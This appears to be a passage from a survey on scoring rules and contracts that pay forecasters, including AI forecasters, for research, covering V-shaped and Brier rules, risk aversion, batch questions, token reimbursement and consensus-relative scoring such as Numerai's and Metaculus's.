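Suppose research that would settle the question costs $40. The cap must exceed $80 when the consensus is 50%, $800 when it is 95% and $4,000 when it is 99%. In all three cases the buyer expects to pay the informed forecaster about $80, because the rule rarely pays the top amount on a near-certain question. But at 99%, the buyer must credibly promise $4,000 and have it ready for the one time in a hundred when the consensus is wrong.

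### What the buyer pays for the work

A copier still expects $30 under the V-shaped rule, which is a lot for doing no research, though less than the $79 it expects under the Brier payment. To get $10 of research done in the running example, the buyer needs a cap just above $70 and expects to pay the forecaster about $31, compared with $250 and $207 under the Brier payment.

Even under the V-shaped rule, the buyer would lose money on some worthwhile research. In the earlier example of a venture, the research was worth $50 to the buyer and cost $40. The rule would need a cap of $280, and the buyer would expect to pay $124. This buyer profits from commissioning research only if it costs less than about $16, or about $2.40 under the Brier payment. As long as the forecaster never has to pay the buyer, no rule can bring the expected payment in this example below 3.1 times the cost of the work.

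In the earlier *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, Zermeño Vallés (2012) looked for the contract that gets a given level of effort from an expert for the lowest expected payment. Payments in this model cannot be negative but have no cap. If more effort always yields more information, with diminishing returns, the cheapest contract again offers a choice of two bets. In the thesis's example, a gambler hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers, and the expert chooses between a payment made only if the Celtics win and one made only if the Lakers win. The belief at which the expert switches bets can differ from the starting belief, but the two are the same when research either succeeds or finds nothing.

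Such a contract sometimes pays the expert only when the buyer's decision turns out badly. The venture is worth undertaking at any probability above 0.6, so the buyer should go ahead at 0.65, yet a forecaster who estimates 0.65 will take the "below" option. The buyer might prefer to reward only advice that proves right, but that would mean moving the lowest point of the V to 0.6, which would reduce the gain from work from $14.29 to $8.33. Zermeño Vallés finds that separating the expert's bet from the buyer's decision usually improves both the research and the decision.

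Separating real work from copied consensus is harder when the outcome becomes known only if the buyer acts. If an expert advises against a project and the buyer cancels it, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the expert must receive the same fee whether the advice was right or wrong. That weakens the incentive to investigate. Zermeño Vallés shows that undertaking a project with slightly unfavourable prospects can be worthwhile, because the contract can then reward better research.

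### Recovering an exact probability

The buyer of the venture forecast needs to know whether the probability is 0.65 or 0.5, but the V-shaped rule gives the forecaster no incentive to distinguish between them. For a given outcome, the payment depends only on whether the report is above or below the consensus of 0.7. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it elicits only which side of the consensus the forecaster is on.

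Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix in a small amount of a strictly proper rule. For example, the buyer could add 90% of the V-shaped payment to 10% of the Brier payment. The total never exceeds $100, the forecaster's exact belief becomes the single best report, and the gain from work falls only from $14.29 to $13.26.

The incentive to be exact is then weak. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.71 loses 36 cents on average. That loss is enough to make it report 0.9 if it already has the number, but not if working out the number costs another dollar in computation, because the forecaster will stop once it knows which side to take. Weighting the two rules equally would raise the penalty to about $1.80 and cut the gain from work to $9.14.

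### A consensus that is out of date

The V-shaped rule also relies on the buyer knowing what the forecaster would believe without doing the work. If the contract uses a price of 0.7 but the market has since moved to 0.75, a forecaster can look up the new price, choose "above" and expect $32.14 without doing any research of its own.

Worse, the incentive to do research may disappear. If the research would move the forecaster's belief from 0.75 to either 0.79 or 0.71, the forecaster will choose "above" in both cases, so it gains nothing from the research. Even the Brier payment would offer 16 cents for it, and the V-shaped rule would offer $2.67 if its lowest point were correctly placed at 0.75.

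Li and colleagues show that if the assumed consensus is wrong by some amount, the gain from work falls by at most three times that amount, multiplied by the cap. For an error of five percentage points and a cap of $100, the limit is $15. The whole gain in the running example is only $14.29, so the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it. Small errors do less harm when the research is likely to change beliefs a lot.

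The ten-day-old prices in ForecastBench's prompts would be a poor basis for a V-shaped rule, because entrants could profit by looking up newer ones. A buyer would do better to use the live price at the moment the forecaster starts work and to set a short deadline. In a thinly traded market, the forecaster might also try to move the price before the contract fixes it. If it pushed the price from 70 to 60 cents while still believing the probability was 0.7, the expected payment from the "above" option would rise from $30 to $46.67.

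For repeated tasks without a market, such as peer grading, the buyer can estimate the consensus from past results, for example the average mark in a class. The loss from using the estimate becomes small as the number of past cases grows. This method doesn't work for a one-off political question, which has no past results.

### When the starting belief is unknown

The V-shaped rule is still the best choice when the buyer doesn't know what the research will find, because the same two payments are best for any findings. The buyer has reason to consider a curved rule only when they don't know the belief from which the research starts. This happens when no consensus exists, or when a forecaster works in stages, because each finding changes the starting point for the next. For example, a forecaster whose first search moves its belief from 0.7 to 0.8 has nothing more to gain under the V-shaped rule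 from evidence that would leave its belief between 0.75 and 0.85.

*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) looks for the rule with the largest worst-case gain when the buyer knows only a set of possible starting beliefs and findings. The expected payment to an honest forecaster must lie between zero and the cap, but individual payments have no limit. With a known consensus of 0.7, the best rule is again V-shaped, but it now falls to zero at the consensus, so a copier expects nothing. The gain in the running example rises to $47.62. However, a forecaster who chooses "above" must pay the buyer $233.33 if the event doesn't happen, which few small operators could accept on every question.

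If the set contains a limited number of possibilities, a computer can find the best rule efficiently. Its curve consists of straight pieces, often with several corners. For two broader kinds of uncertainty, Chen and Yu recover the familiar rules. Both results are about very small pieces of research, for which

gain from work ≈ ½ × curvature of G at the starting belief × average squared movement

In the first case, the buyer knows only that the research will typically move the belief by at least some minimum amount, and the starting belief could be anywhere. The worst starting belief is then the one where G is least curved. Because G has to fit between zero and the cap, extra curvature in one place means less in another, so the best choice is the same curvature everywhere, which is the quadratic rule. Chen and Yu prove that this is the only best choice among smooth rules as the minimum movement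 shrinks towards zero.

In the second case, the forecaster predicts the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and research means tossing it again. On average, a new toss moves the forecast less when it is near 0% or 100%. After four heads in eight tosses, a forecaster who started with no view about the bias puts the chance of another head at 50%. One more toss moves this by about 4.5 percentage points either way. After eight heads in eight tosses, the forecast is 90%. Another head raises it by 0.9 points, while a tail, which is unlikely, lowers it by 8.2. The average squared movement at 90% is slightly more than a third of that at 50%.

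To reward each extra toss equally, a rule must have more curvature near certainty. The logarithmic rule has exactly the right amount, because its curvature is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], and Chen and Yu find that it is the best rule as the number of tosses grows. Their result excludes beliefs extremely close to 0 or 1, and it requires a limit on expected payments rather than actual ones, because the logarithmic score would exceed any limit on actual payments.

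The coin is a reasonable model for an AI forecaster that builds up a base rate from past cases one at a time, but it fits less well when a search might turn up one decisive document. In any case, a buyer who has a live market price and is commissioning a single piece of research knows the starting belief, so neither result is a reason to prefer the quadratic or logarithmic rule.

### Forecasters that dislike risk

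The calculations above assume a forecaster that cares only about its average payment. Under the Brier payment, a risk-averse forecaster moves its report towards 50%, where the two possible payments are equal. Reporting five percentage points closer to 50% than its true belief lowers its average payment by only 25 cents but narrows the gap between the two payments by $10, so even a mildly cautious forecaster has reason to do it to some extent.

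Liu and Saona describe risk aversion with exponential utility, in which a single number measures how much the forecaster dislikes risk. Under the Brier payment, a forecaster that values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38 in cash reports about 0.82 when its actual estimate is 0.9. If it does no research and adopts a market price of 0.7 as its estimate, it reports about 0.64. A buyer who measures copying by closeness to the price could mistake that report for independent work.

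The V-shaped rule has a similar problem. At a belief of 0.7, both options pay the same on average, but a 30% chance of $100 is riskier than a 70% chance of $42.86. The same cautious forecaster prefers "above" until its belief falls below about 0.645, so it would wrongly choose "above" at a belief of 0.66.

Liu and Saona show how to correct the payments. The best rule still has two options, and the forecaster switches between them exactly at the consensus. The payments depend on the consensus and the forecaster's degree of risk aversion, but not on what the research might find. The table compares this rule with a simpler correction that adjusts only the $42.86 payment, using the cautious forecaster from the running example.

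| | Best rule for this forecaster | Simpler correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Above" pays, if the event happens / does not | $100 / $0 | $31.60 / $0 |
| "Below" pays, if the event happens / does not | $44.82 / $100 | $0 / $100 |
| Highest research cost the forecaster will accept | $17.67 | $11.81 |
| Buyer's expected payment for researched forecasts | about $81 | about $39 |

Under the best rule, this forecaster would accept a higher research cost than the $14.29 that a risk-neutral forecaster would accept, because it values the less uncertain income that research brings as well as the higher average. But in an example that Liu and Saona work through, the incentive first rises with risk aversion and eventually falls towards zero. The rule is also best only in that it gives the strongest incentive under a fixed cap. A buyer who cares about the average bill might well choose the simpler correction,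 which costs less than half as much.

Both corrections require the buyer to know how risk-averse the forecaster is. Liu and Saona prove that few rules with fixed payments are proper for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from some freedom in the payments for reports of exactly 0 or 1, these rules either ignore the report or pay one amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller amount when it doesn't. Under the second kind of rule, the forecaster switches sides at 50%, wherever the consensus is. In the running example, this gives the forecaster no reason to do the research, since always saying "yes" would earn the higher payment just as often.

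The buyer can avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, an approach that Liu and Saona trace to earlier work. If the only possible payments are $100 and nothing, a forecaster that maximises expected utility will maximise its chance of winning. Under the V-shaped rule, the "below" option would pay the $100 for certain if the event didn't happen, and the "above" option would give a 42.86% chance of the $100 if it did. The forecaster would then switch from "below" to "above" at a probability of exactly 0.7, however cautious it was.

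## Paying for degrees of effort and for many questions

In the examples so far, the forecaster either does a fixed piece of research or skips it. The operator of an AI forecaster can usually adjust the effort more finely, by paying for one more search or one more run of the model, spending more on some questions than on others, or stopping early if nothing turns up.

### The price of one more flip

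The coin with an unknown bias, used earlier to compare the quadratic and logarithmic rules, is also a convenient model of gradual research. Its bias, or true chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster can now buy practice flips at a fixed price before predicting the next toss. After k heads in n flips, the best forecast for the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

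Under a Brier payment with a top payment of $1, another flip is worth the average squared distance by which it moves the forecast. Averaged over all coins and all earlier results, this comes to

value of the next flip = 1 ÷ [6(n + 2)(n + 3)] dollars

The first flip is worth 2.8 cents and the tenth about 0.13 cents. If a flip costs $0.0001 and the forecaster must fix the number in advance, it buys 39. The 39th is worth slightly more than it costs and the 40th slightly less. (A V-shaped rule with the same cap would buy 49, but the report would reveal only which side of 50% the forecaster was on.)

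The remaining error after n flips, measured as the expected squared distance between the forecast and the coin's true bias, is 1 ÷ [6(n + 2)]. After 39 flips it is 0.0041, so the forecast is typically off by about six percentage points. Halving the squared error takes 80 flips. The value of another flip is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number already made, so the buyer must pay about four times as much to get twice as many flips. With a top payment of $4, the forecaster buys 80 flips, and the buyer's expected payment rises from 83 cents to $3.33. On average, the buyer spends an extra $2.50 for 41 flips that together cost the forecaster less than half a cent. Halving the typical error, from six percentage points to three, would take about sixteen times the original pay.

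Neyman credits Osband (1989) with first treating a scoring rule as an incentive to gather information. In Osband's model, a forecaster could make a forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, and the best rule under the model's constraints was quadratic. In 2002, Clemen modeled a forecaster who, like the one above, chooses a sample size before seeing any data.

### Ranking rules by the error they leave

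In work with George Noarov and Matt Weinberg, Neyman lets the forecaster look at each result before deciding whether to flip again. If flips are cheap, a forecaster facing a coin with bias p stops after about

√[p(1 − p) × G″(p) ÷ (2 × price of a flip)] flips

Here G″ is the curvature of G, the honest forecaster's expected payment. Under the Brier payment, G″ is constant, so in the example the forecaster buys about 50 flips for a fair coin and about 30 for one that lands heads 90% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, G″ is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which cancels the first factor, so the forecaster buys the same number of flips for every coin.

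To compare rules fairly, Neyman puts them on a common scale. A forecaster who makes no flips scores 0, and one who knows the bias of every coin scores 1 on average. The incentivization index of a rule is then

index = ∫₀¹ [x(1 − x) ÷ G″(x)]^(ℓ/4) dx

The number ℓ sets how heavily the buyer counts large errors: ℓ = 1 means absolute error and ℓ = 2 squared error. For squared error, the result is

expected squared error ≈ √(2 × price of a flip) × index

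A lower index is therefore better. The formula is exact only in the limit as the price of a flip approaches zero, but in simulations the ranking also held at higher prices. In the $1 example, the formula gives an error of 0.0039, close to the 0.0041 for a forecaster who commits to 39 flips.

The table gives the index for squared error. The error falls with the square root of the pay, so squaring the ratio of two indices gives how many times as much a buyer would have to pay under the worse rule for the same precision.

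| Rule | Index | Extra pay needed to match the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for squared error | 0.0718 | – |
| −√[(1 − x)/x], where x is the probability given to the actual outcome | 0.0723 | 1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.0732 | 4% |
| Brier | 0.0802 | 25% |
| Spherical, x/√[x² + (1 − x)²] | 0.0889 | 53% |

For a forecast x above 50%, the curvature of the best rule is proportional to x^(1/3)/(1 − x), and below 50% it is the mirror image. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability x of at least one half earns an amount proportional to x^(4/3) − (1/2)^(4/3). Neyman's worked formula for this case has 5/3 as the exponent, but the general theorem gives 4/3, which also reproduces the index in the table. Under this rule, forecasters flip very lopsided coins the most times. Extra curvature near 0 or 1 costs the buyer little because it raises the payment for only a narrow range of beliefs.

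The ranking depends on which errors the buyer cares about. The logarithmic rule is close to the best at ℓ = 4, and the Brier rule is close to the best at about ℓ = 16, where large errors dominate. The common scale limits only average payments. The logarithmic rule and the best rule for squared error set no lower limit on individual payments, so a buyer who can't collect money from a forecaster can't use either as it stands. The Brier rule avoids this problem, which seems to justify its 25% disadvantage.

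The coin model assumes that the buyer wants a probability. The best contract can be quite different when the buyer wants a forecast of a quantity, such as next year's inflation. Liu and Saona describe a 2026 paper by Wu in which the buyer gets the most precision by paying the whole budget if the forecast is close enough to the result and nothing otherwise.

### Many questions under one budget

Buyers often want forecasts on many questions at once. If the total payment has a cap, the obvious method is to score each question separately and average the scores. Li and colleagues show that this can weaken the incentive in proportion to the number of questions.

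Suppose a batch contains ten yes-or-no questions, each with a consensus of 50%, and the buyer will pay at most $100 for the batch. One piece of research, such as reading a long report, covers the whole batch and has a 10% chance of settling each question. With separate scoring, each question pays at most $10. Knowing an answer raises the expected payment on that question from $5 to $10, so the research is worth 10 × 10% × $5 = $5.

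Now suppose the forecaster may choose one question after doing the research and bet the whole $100 on it. A copier still expects $50. A researcher has a 65% chance of settling at least one question, and then collects $100, so the research is worth about $33. With 100 questions and a 1% chance of settling each, the research is worth about $32 under the single bet but only 50 cents under separate scoring. With n questions and a 1/n chance of settling each, the incentive to do research shrinks like 1/n under separate scoring but stays roughly constant under the single bet.

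When the consensus differs between questions, the buyer offers a V-shaped rule on each and pays only on the one where the forecaster expects to earn most. Li and colleagues prove that this always achieves at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive. The buyer needs to know only the consensus on each question. But the forecaster loses nothing by being careless about the questions it doesn't choose, so a buyer who wants all ten forecasts should add a small Brier payment on each.

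The single bet works well here because one piece of research covers all the questions. If the forecaster investigates the questions one at a time, the bet gives it no reason to continue after its first certain answer. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*. In their main model, every question starts at 50%, and research on a question either reveals the answer or finds nothing. The table applies the two payment schemes to ten such questions, again with $100 to spend.

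| Cost and success rate of research on each question | Separate payments of up to $10 | One bet of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $1, finds the answer half the time | Worth $2.50 each; forecaster researches all ten | Worth $25 until the first answer, then nothing; researches two on average |
| Costs $2, finds the answer one time in ten | Worth 50 cents each; researches none | Worth $5 until the first answer, then nothing; researches 6.5 on average |

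When research often settles the questions, Hartline and colleagues add up separate payments, shift the total, and limit it to between zero and the cap. With many questions, the total is seldom far enough from its average to reach either limit. When research seldom succeeds, they pay the forecaster the full sum if it answers at least a threshold number of questions and gets none wrong. A threshold of one has the same effect as the single bet.

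Higher thresholds can save the buyer money. Suppose research always finds the answer, and the buyer pays $100 only if all ten answers are right. Guessing on one question instead of researching it halves the chance of being paid, and guessing on all ten leaves a chance of about one in a thousand. The forecaster will therefore research every question as long as each costs less than about $9.99. With separate payments of up to $10 a question, the forecaster would do the research only if it cost less than $5 a question. But the saving depends on research always finding the answer. If research gave the right answer 90% of the time, a diligent forecaster would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

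Finding the exact best scheme is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when the buyer's value for the batch is the sum of its values for the individual questions. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of their two simple schemes always obtains at least 1/1,091 of the best achievable value. That fraction is too small to be a practical guarantee, but it does not shrink as the number of questions grows. A similar result holds when the forecaster chooses each question after seeing what it found on the last, as long as it continues whenever one more question would earn at least as much as it costs to work on.

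### Research that takes time

A forecaster may also need to keep looking for evidence for weeks. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who searches a company's accounts for a red flag. In each period, the analyst decides whether to do another period of work, which may turn up a piece of evidence. Once it does, there is nothing more to learn. If evidence is more likely to turn up when the forecasted event is going to happen, each period without any lowers the event's probability. The buyer wants the analyst to keep working for as long as possible, but can't observe the work or its results.

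Paying the analyst on a single score at the end sustains as much work as any contract could in three situations: when fruitless work leaves the forecast unchanged, when any evidence settles the question, and when only one kind of evidence can turn up. In the last two, the forecast drifts while the analyst works, so the lowest point of the payment curve generally shouldn't be at the starting consensus. The buyer has to place it where the analyst is willing both to start and to continue.

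A single final score can fail when evidence may point either way without being conclusive and the forecast drifts slowly over many periods. The payments that best motivate work at a forecast of 40% differ from those that work best at 20%, and a fixed rule has to compromise between them. Li and Libgober get more work from the analyst with a contract whose rewards decline over time. The analyst can lock in a bet on "yes" or "no" at any date. With a cap of $100, "yes" always pays $100 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, "no" pays $66.67 if the analyst chose it when the forecast without evidence was 40%, but only $42.86 if that forecast had fallen to 30%. At each date, an analyst who has found nothing values the two bets equally, so the contract acts as a V-shaped rule whose lowest point moves with the forecast.

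The dates matter because, if the buyer asked for only one report at the end, the analyst would pick the generous early "no" bet even after working for longer. Rewards that rose over time would be worse, because the analyst could stop working, wait, and then claim to have found something.

Li and Libgober calculate the gain for a ten-period example in which the event starts at 67%. If the event is going to happen, a period of work finds evidence for "yes" with probability 1/3 and evidence for "no" with probability 1/10. If it isn't, those probabilities are 1/10 and 1/5. After ten periods with no evidence either way, the forecast falls to about 19%. With a $100 cap, the best single score keeps the forecaster working for all ten periods only if each costs less than about $4.10, whereas the best dated contract does so up to about $4.90. The improvement is modest, and there is none with only two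 periods. Still, one more period of work can be worth a lot to a buyer if it would change the decision.

For AI forecasters, the dated contract seems best suited to questions on which news arrives slowly. An agent that can run a hundred searches at once could do ten periods' work before the first deadline, so the number of periods elapsed would be a poor measure of its effort.

### Fitting the payment to the cost

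A buyer who knows what the research costs can look for the smallest payment that makes it worthwhile. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, solve this problem for any number of outcomes when payments have no cap and the forecaster never owes money. The buyer offers one bet on each outcome, all with the same expected value under the consensus forecast. With two outcomes, this is the V-shaped rule, scaled down until it just covers the cost of the research.

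Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and research costing $40 would reveal the winner. The cheapest contract lets the forecaster name one candidate and pays $40, $66.67 or $100 respectively if that candidate wins. A copier expects $20 whichever candidate it names. A researcher always names the winner and expects $60, which leaves $20 after paying for the research. With two outcomes, the same research cost the buyer about $80, because a copier guesses right more easily.

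The formula reduces everything the research might find to one number, V. For each possible finding, the buyer divides the new probability of every outcome by its consensus probability and keeps the largest ratio. V is the average of these largest ratios, and the copier's expected payment must be the cost of the research divided by V − 1. In the three-candidate example, V is 3, so the expected payment is $40 ÷ 2 = $20. If the research barely moves the forecast, V is close to 1 and the contract becomes very expensive.

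When a buyer doesn't know an operator's costs, it matters more if effort comes in degrees and the buyer also cares how much it pays than if the buyer only wants the strongest incentive under a cap. Li and colleagues describe follow-up work in which the buyer does better by offering a menu of V-shaped rules. Operators with cheap computation choose different rules from those with expensive computation, so the buyer no longer has to fit one contract to both.

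A buyer with a long series of similar questions could instead learn the right payments by trial. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) covers the case where the buyer starts out knowing neither the forecaster's costs nor what the research is likely to reveal. The buyer can begin by paying the forecaster a share of the buyer's profit, then repeatedly halve the range of possible shares to find where the forecaster moves from one level of effort to the next. If each extra level brings less new information than the one before, finding these points for five levels to within one part in a thousand takes on the order of 50 trials. The buyer must be able to tell which level of effort each contract produced. An operator that expected many more contracts might also put in less effort in the early rounds to make its costs look higher than they are.

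### Paying for tokens directly

AI agents fit some of these assumptions better than people do. Like flips, tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) have a posted price. A buyer with access to the same system can run it on resolved questions at several levels of effort and measure how much the extra work changes its forecasts, which would be hard to do with a human analyst. The assumption that flips are independent is less realistic, because repeated runs of one model share the same training and often the same sources.

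The assumption that the buyer can't observe effort is the most open to question, because a provider's records show how many tokens a run used. In the coin example, 80 flips cost the forecaster 0.8 cents, but the buyer had to pay $3.33 on average through the Brier payment to induce them. A buyer who could count flips would just pay for 80. Similarly, Hartline and colleagues point out that a buyer who could see which questions in a batch the forecaster had researched could choose the best set that the budget covers and pay the full sum only for completing it.

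A token count, however, measures spending, which was a poor indicator of research in the FutureSim experiment. An operator who earns a margin on every token profits from long transcripts even if they don't improve the forecast. An operator paid only for tokens also has no financial reason to report what the research found.

The buyer can make better use of the meter by sharing the metered cost and keeping the accuracy payment. If the buyer reimburses three-quarters of the cost in the coin example, a flip costs the forecaster a quarter as much, and the $1 Brier payment induces 80 flips instead of 39. The buyer pays about 84 cents in total, compared with $3.33 to induce the same 80 flips with the accuracy payment alone. The forecaster still pays part of the cost of every flip, so it has no reason to buy useless ones.

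This protection fails if the operator's cost is lower than the reimbursement. An operator that owns its hardware or gets a large discount could profit by padding its transcripts. The buyer should therefore reimburse a share of what the operator actually pays, or buy the tokens itself and give the operator a fixed allowance. With an allowance, the operator no longer saves money by skipping research, and even a small accuracy payment gives it a reason to use the tokens well.

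## Paying only for improvement on the public forecast

Under the $100 Brier payment, a copier at a consensus of 0.7 expects $79 and a forecaster who does the research expects $83, so nearly all the money pays for something the buyer already has. The usual remedy is to score the consensus like any other forecast and pay only the difference:

payment = $100 × [(c − x)² − (r − x)²]

As before, c is the consensus, r the report and x the outcome. The buyer subtracts what a copier would have earned, $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't. These amounts don't depend on the report, so the forecaster still does best by reporting its true belief, and the research still adds $4.

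| What the forecaster does | Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the consensus | 0.7 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Researches, and the evidence is favourable | 0.9 | $8 | −$32 | $4 |
| Researches, and the evidence is unfavourable | 0.5 | −$16 | $24 | $4 |

Paying only for improvement on the public forecast cuts the buyer's bill for a researched forecast from $83 to $4, so the same budget supports payments about twenty times larger. In the venture example, the buyer had to pay $124 under the V-shaped rule for research that cost $40. With the consensus subtracted, the buyer multiplies the payments by ten and expects to pay $40.

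The payment rewards any improvement on the consensus, even one that takes little work. If events priced at 10% happened only 7% of the time, a forecaster could earn about nine cents on each such question by lowering the forecast to 7%. The buyer would do better to correct the consensus first and pay only for further improvement.

### Who covers the losses

The saving depends on the forecaster being able to lose money. A researcher loses money on three questions in ten. At ten times the payments in the table, it loses $320 if it reports 0.9 and the event doesn't happen.

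Suppose the buyer paid for gains but didn't charge for losses. A forecaster with no information beyond the consensus of 0.7 would then report 0. It would collect $49 if the event didn't happen and owe nothing if it did, so its expected payment would be $14.70. Research would add only $1.60, less than half of what it adds when losses count. A fee large enough to cover any loss wouldn't solve the problem either, because a forecaster that copied the consensus would also collect the fee.

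Settling many questions together makes a researcher less likely to owe money. Over 100 independent questions like the one in the table, a researcher expects to earn $400, with a standard deviation of about $165, and owes money less than 1% of the time. If the buyer waived losses only when the total for the batch was negative, a copier could still gamble on one question and copy the consensus on the rest, but it would make its $14.70 once per batch instead of once per question.

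The more direct solution is to have the forecaster deposit a stake beforehand, which the buyer draws on if the forecaster loses. A forecaster willing to stake money against a market price could also trade in the market itself. The buyer's contract is therefore most useful when the market is too thin to absorb a large bet, or when the consensus is a crowd median that nobody can trade against.

Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on the pooled stock predictions of outside participants, runs a large scheme of this kind. Participants stake the fund's cryptocurrency, NMR, on their own models. Numerai's *Staking* sets out the formula for rounds opening since 6 November 2026:

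return on stake = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

Numerai limits the return to between −100% and +200%. The measures' names suggest that they are variants of two older ones: CORR, which measures a model's correlation with the stock outcomes, and MMC, which measures its contribution to the pooled forecast (the "Meta Model"). Numerai gives models without a stake no weight in the pool.

When a participant loses, Numerai destroys the tokens so that it never profits from a participant's failure. A buyer who did the same would pay more. In the running example, the forecaster's gains average $9.60 a question and its losses $5.60, so a buyer pays a net $4 if it keeps the losses and the full $9.60 if it destroys them.

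### Contribution to a pooled forecast

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* describes how to calculate the older contribution measure. Numerai ranks and rescales the predictions of both a model and the Meta Model, removes the part of the model's predictions that the Meta Model explains, and measures how well the remainder lines up with the outcomes. An exact copy of the Meta Model has no remainder, so it scores zero.

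A contribution measure gives a different result from the subtraction above when a forecaster has real information but overreacts to it. For example, the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market price on its own, but blending the two did better than the price alone. It would lose money if the buyer paid the difference in Brier scores, while a contribution measure could reward it. But paying on MMC alone would encourage forecasters to submit only the unusual part of a prediction. A fund can add that to a pool, but it's no use to a buyer who needs a probability.

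Numerai explained in an earlier forum post why it wanted to pay for contribution alone. Some participants with large stakes persistently hurt the fund's portfolio but still made money, because their predictions correlated reasonably well with the outcomes. Stakes had returned 30.65% on average over a year in which the fund did poorly. The current formula is a compromise, since a model that reproduced the Meta Model could presumably still earn something from the NCORR term.

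### How soon skill shows

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call the consensus's Brier score minus the forecaster's the Alpha Score. Their benchmark asks AI agents to forecast Polymarket questions and records the answers on a blockchain. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of the Alpha Score on one question is

4q(1 − q)(r − c)²

A copier has r = c, so it always scores zero. In the running example, the average variance is 0.0272, so it takes about 70 questions, as before, for the expected gain to reach two standard errors above zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a stricter standard, an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, which would take about 105 questions.

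The second column below shows how many forecasts they calculate a buyer would need to detect smaller edges. They assume that every question is a coin flip and that the agent always differs from the price by 15 percentage points. The third column applies the same test to an agent that always differs from the price by the right amount, so a smaller edge comes from smaller differences.

| True edge in Brier points | Forecasts needed, 15-point disagreements | Forecasts needed, moves of the right size |
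|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | about 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 620 |
| 0.02 | 348 | about 310 |
| 0.05 | 56 | about 120 |

Halving the edge from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples the number of forecasts in the second column but only doubles it in the third. An agent that disagrees with the public forecast by 15 points and gains only 0.01 is overreacting, which adds noise. Both columns assume independent questions, so a buyer with several questions about the same election would need more forecasts.

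Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested their method only on simulated agents, some of which they labeled with the names of real models. Three agents had real information, with measured edges between 0.003 and 0.005, but none was distinguishable from the market after about 350 forecasts. Two others followed the price with added noise and finished below zero.

They also suggest scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market. This would raise the agent's average edge but leave the evidence about as strong as before, because copied questions add neither gain nor noise to the total. A buyer who pays for each question doesn't have to wait to find out whether the forecaster is skilled, but a buyer deciding whether to renew a contract does.

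### Ratios and peer comparisons

The Brier skill score, common in meteorology, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. On the 57 resolved market questions in ForecastBench's human set, Dominus reports a Brier score of 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, so the superforecasters' skill score is about 17%.

The ratio is easier to interpret, but a buyer shouldn't base payment on it question by question. At a consensus of 0.7, the reference's error is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Dividing by these makes a given error count more than five times as much when the event happens, so forecasters lean towards "yes". A forecaster who believes the consensus does best by reporting about 0.93, which gives an expected skill score of 43% with no research. If the buyer averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before dividing,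 no single outcome changes the denominator much and the distortion largely disappears.

A third method compares forecasters with one another. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the question. Peer scores add up to zero across all participants, but a forecaster who copies the crowd's median usually gets a positive score, because the median tends to score better than the average participant.

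Suppose three people forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a copier submits their median, 0.7. Its peer score is +2.8 if the event happens and +19.6 if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a similar result for Brier scores. A forecaster who knows nothing about a question does at least as well by submitting the crowd's average as by leaving the question blank.

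Metaculus used to subtract the crowd median's score from each forecaster's score, so anyone who copied the median got exactly zero. It switched to peer scores partly because the median was so hard to beat that most participants had negative scores, which many found demoralising. A buyer who subtracts the consensus score can expect forecasters who can't beat it to be discouraged too, though the buyer may not lose much if they leave.

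Metaculus's old method paid even copiers who scored zero, because prizes were proportional to the exponential of the score, and the exponential of zero is one. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the median would have won its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize pool. Ten such bots would almost certainly have taken most of it. Metaculus now divides the pool in proportion to the square of each participant's total peer score and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring favours the leaders, but a copier with a positive total still gets a share.

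### Ways to profit without research

An operator can defeat any scheme that forgives losses by opening more than one account. If the consensus is 0.7, the operator could report 1 from the first account and 0 from the second, then abandon whichever loses. It would collect $9 if the event happened and $49 if it didn't. With full stakes, the two accounts would together lose $82 if the event happened and $2 if it didn't.

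Peer scoring also lets a forecaster gain by lowering the average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that she could use puppet accounts to enter bad forecasts on the questions she chose. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once, and its bot tournaments allow one prize-eligible bot per user. A liquid market price is a safer reference because puppet forecasts don't affect it.

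Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. A forecaster paid for its average improvement should skip any question where it expects to improve less than usual. If the consensus is 5% and the forecaster knows that the event won't happen, a forecast of 0% improves the Brier score by only 0.0025, which would pull down an average of 0.02. Paying for total improvement removes this incentive, since skipping a question and copying the consensus both add zero. The buyer may still get no new information on the questions it cares about most, and would have to offer more for those.

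Ranking by total score also reduces the role of luck. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions each. In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ranked by total, and a bot whose average would have put it in the top five finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

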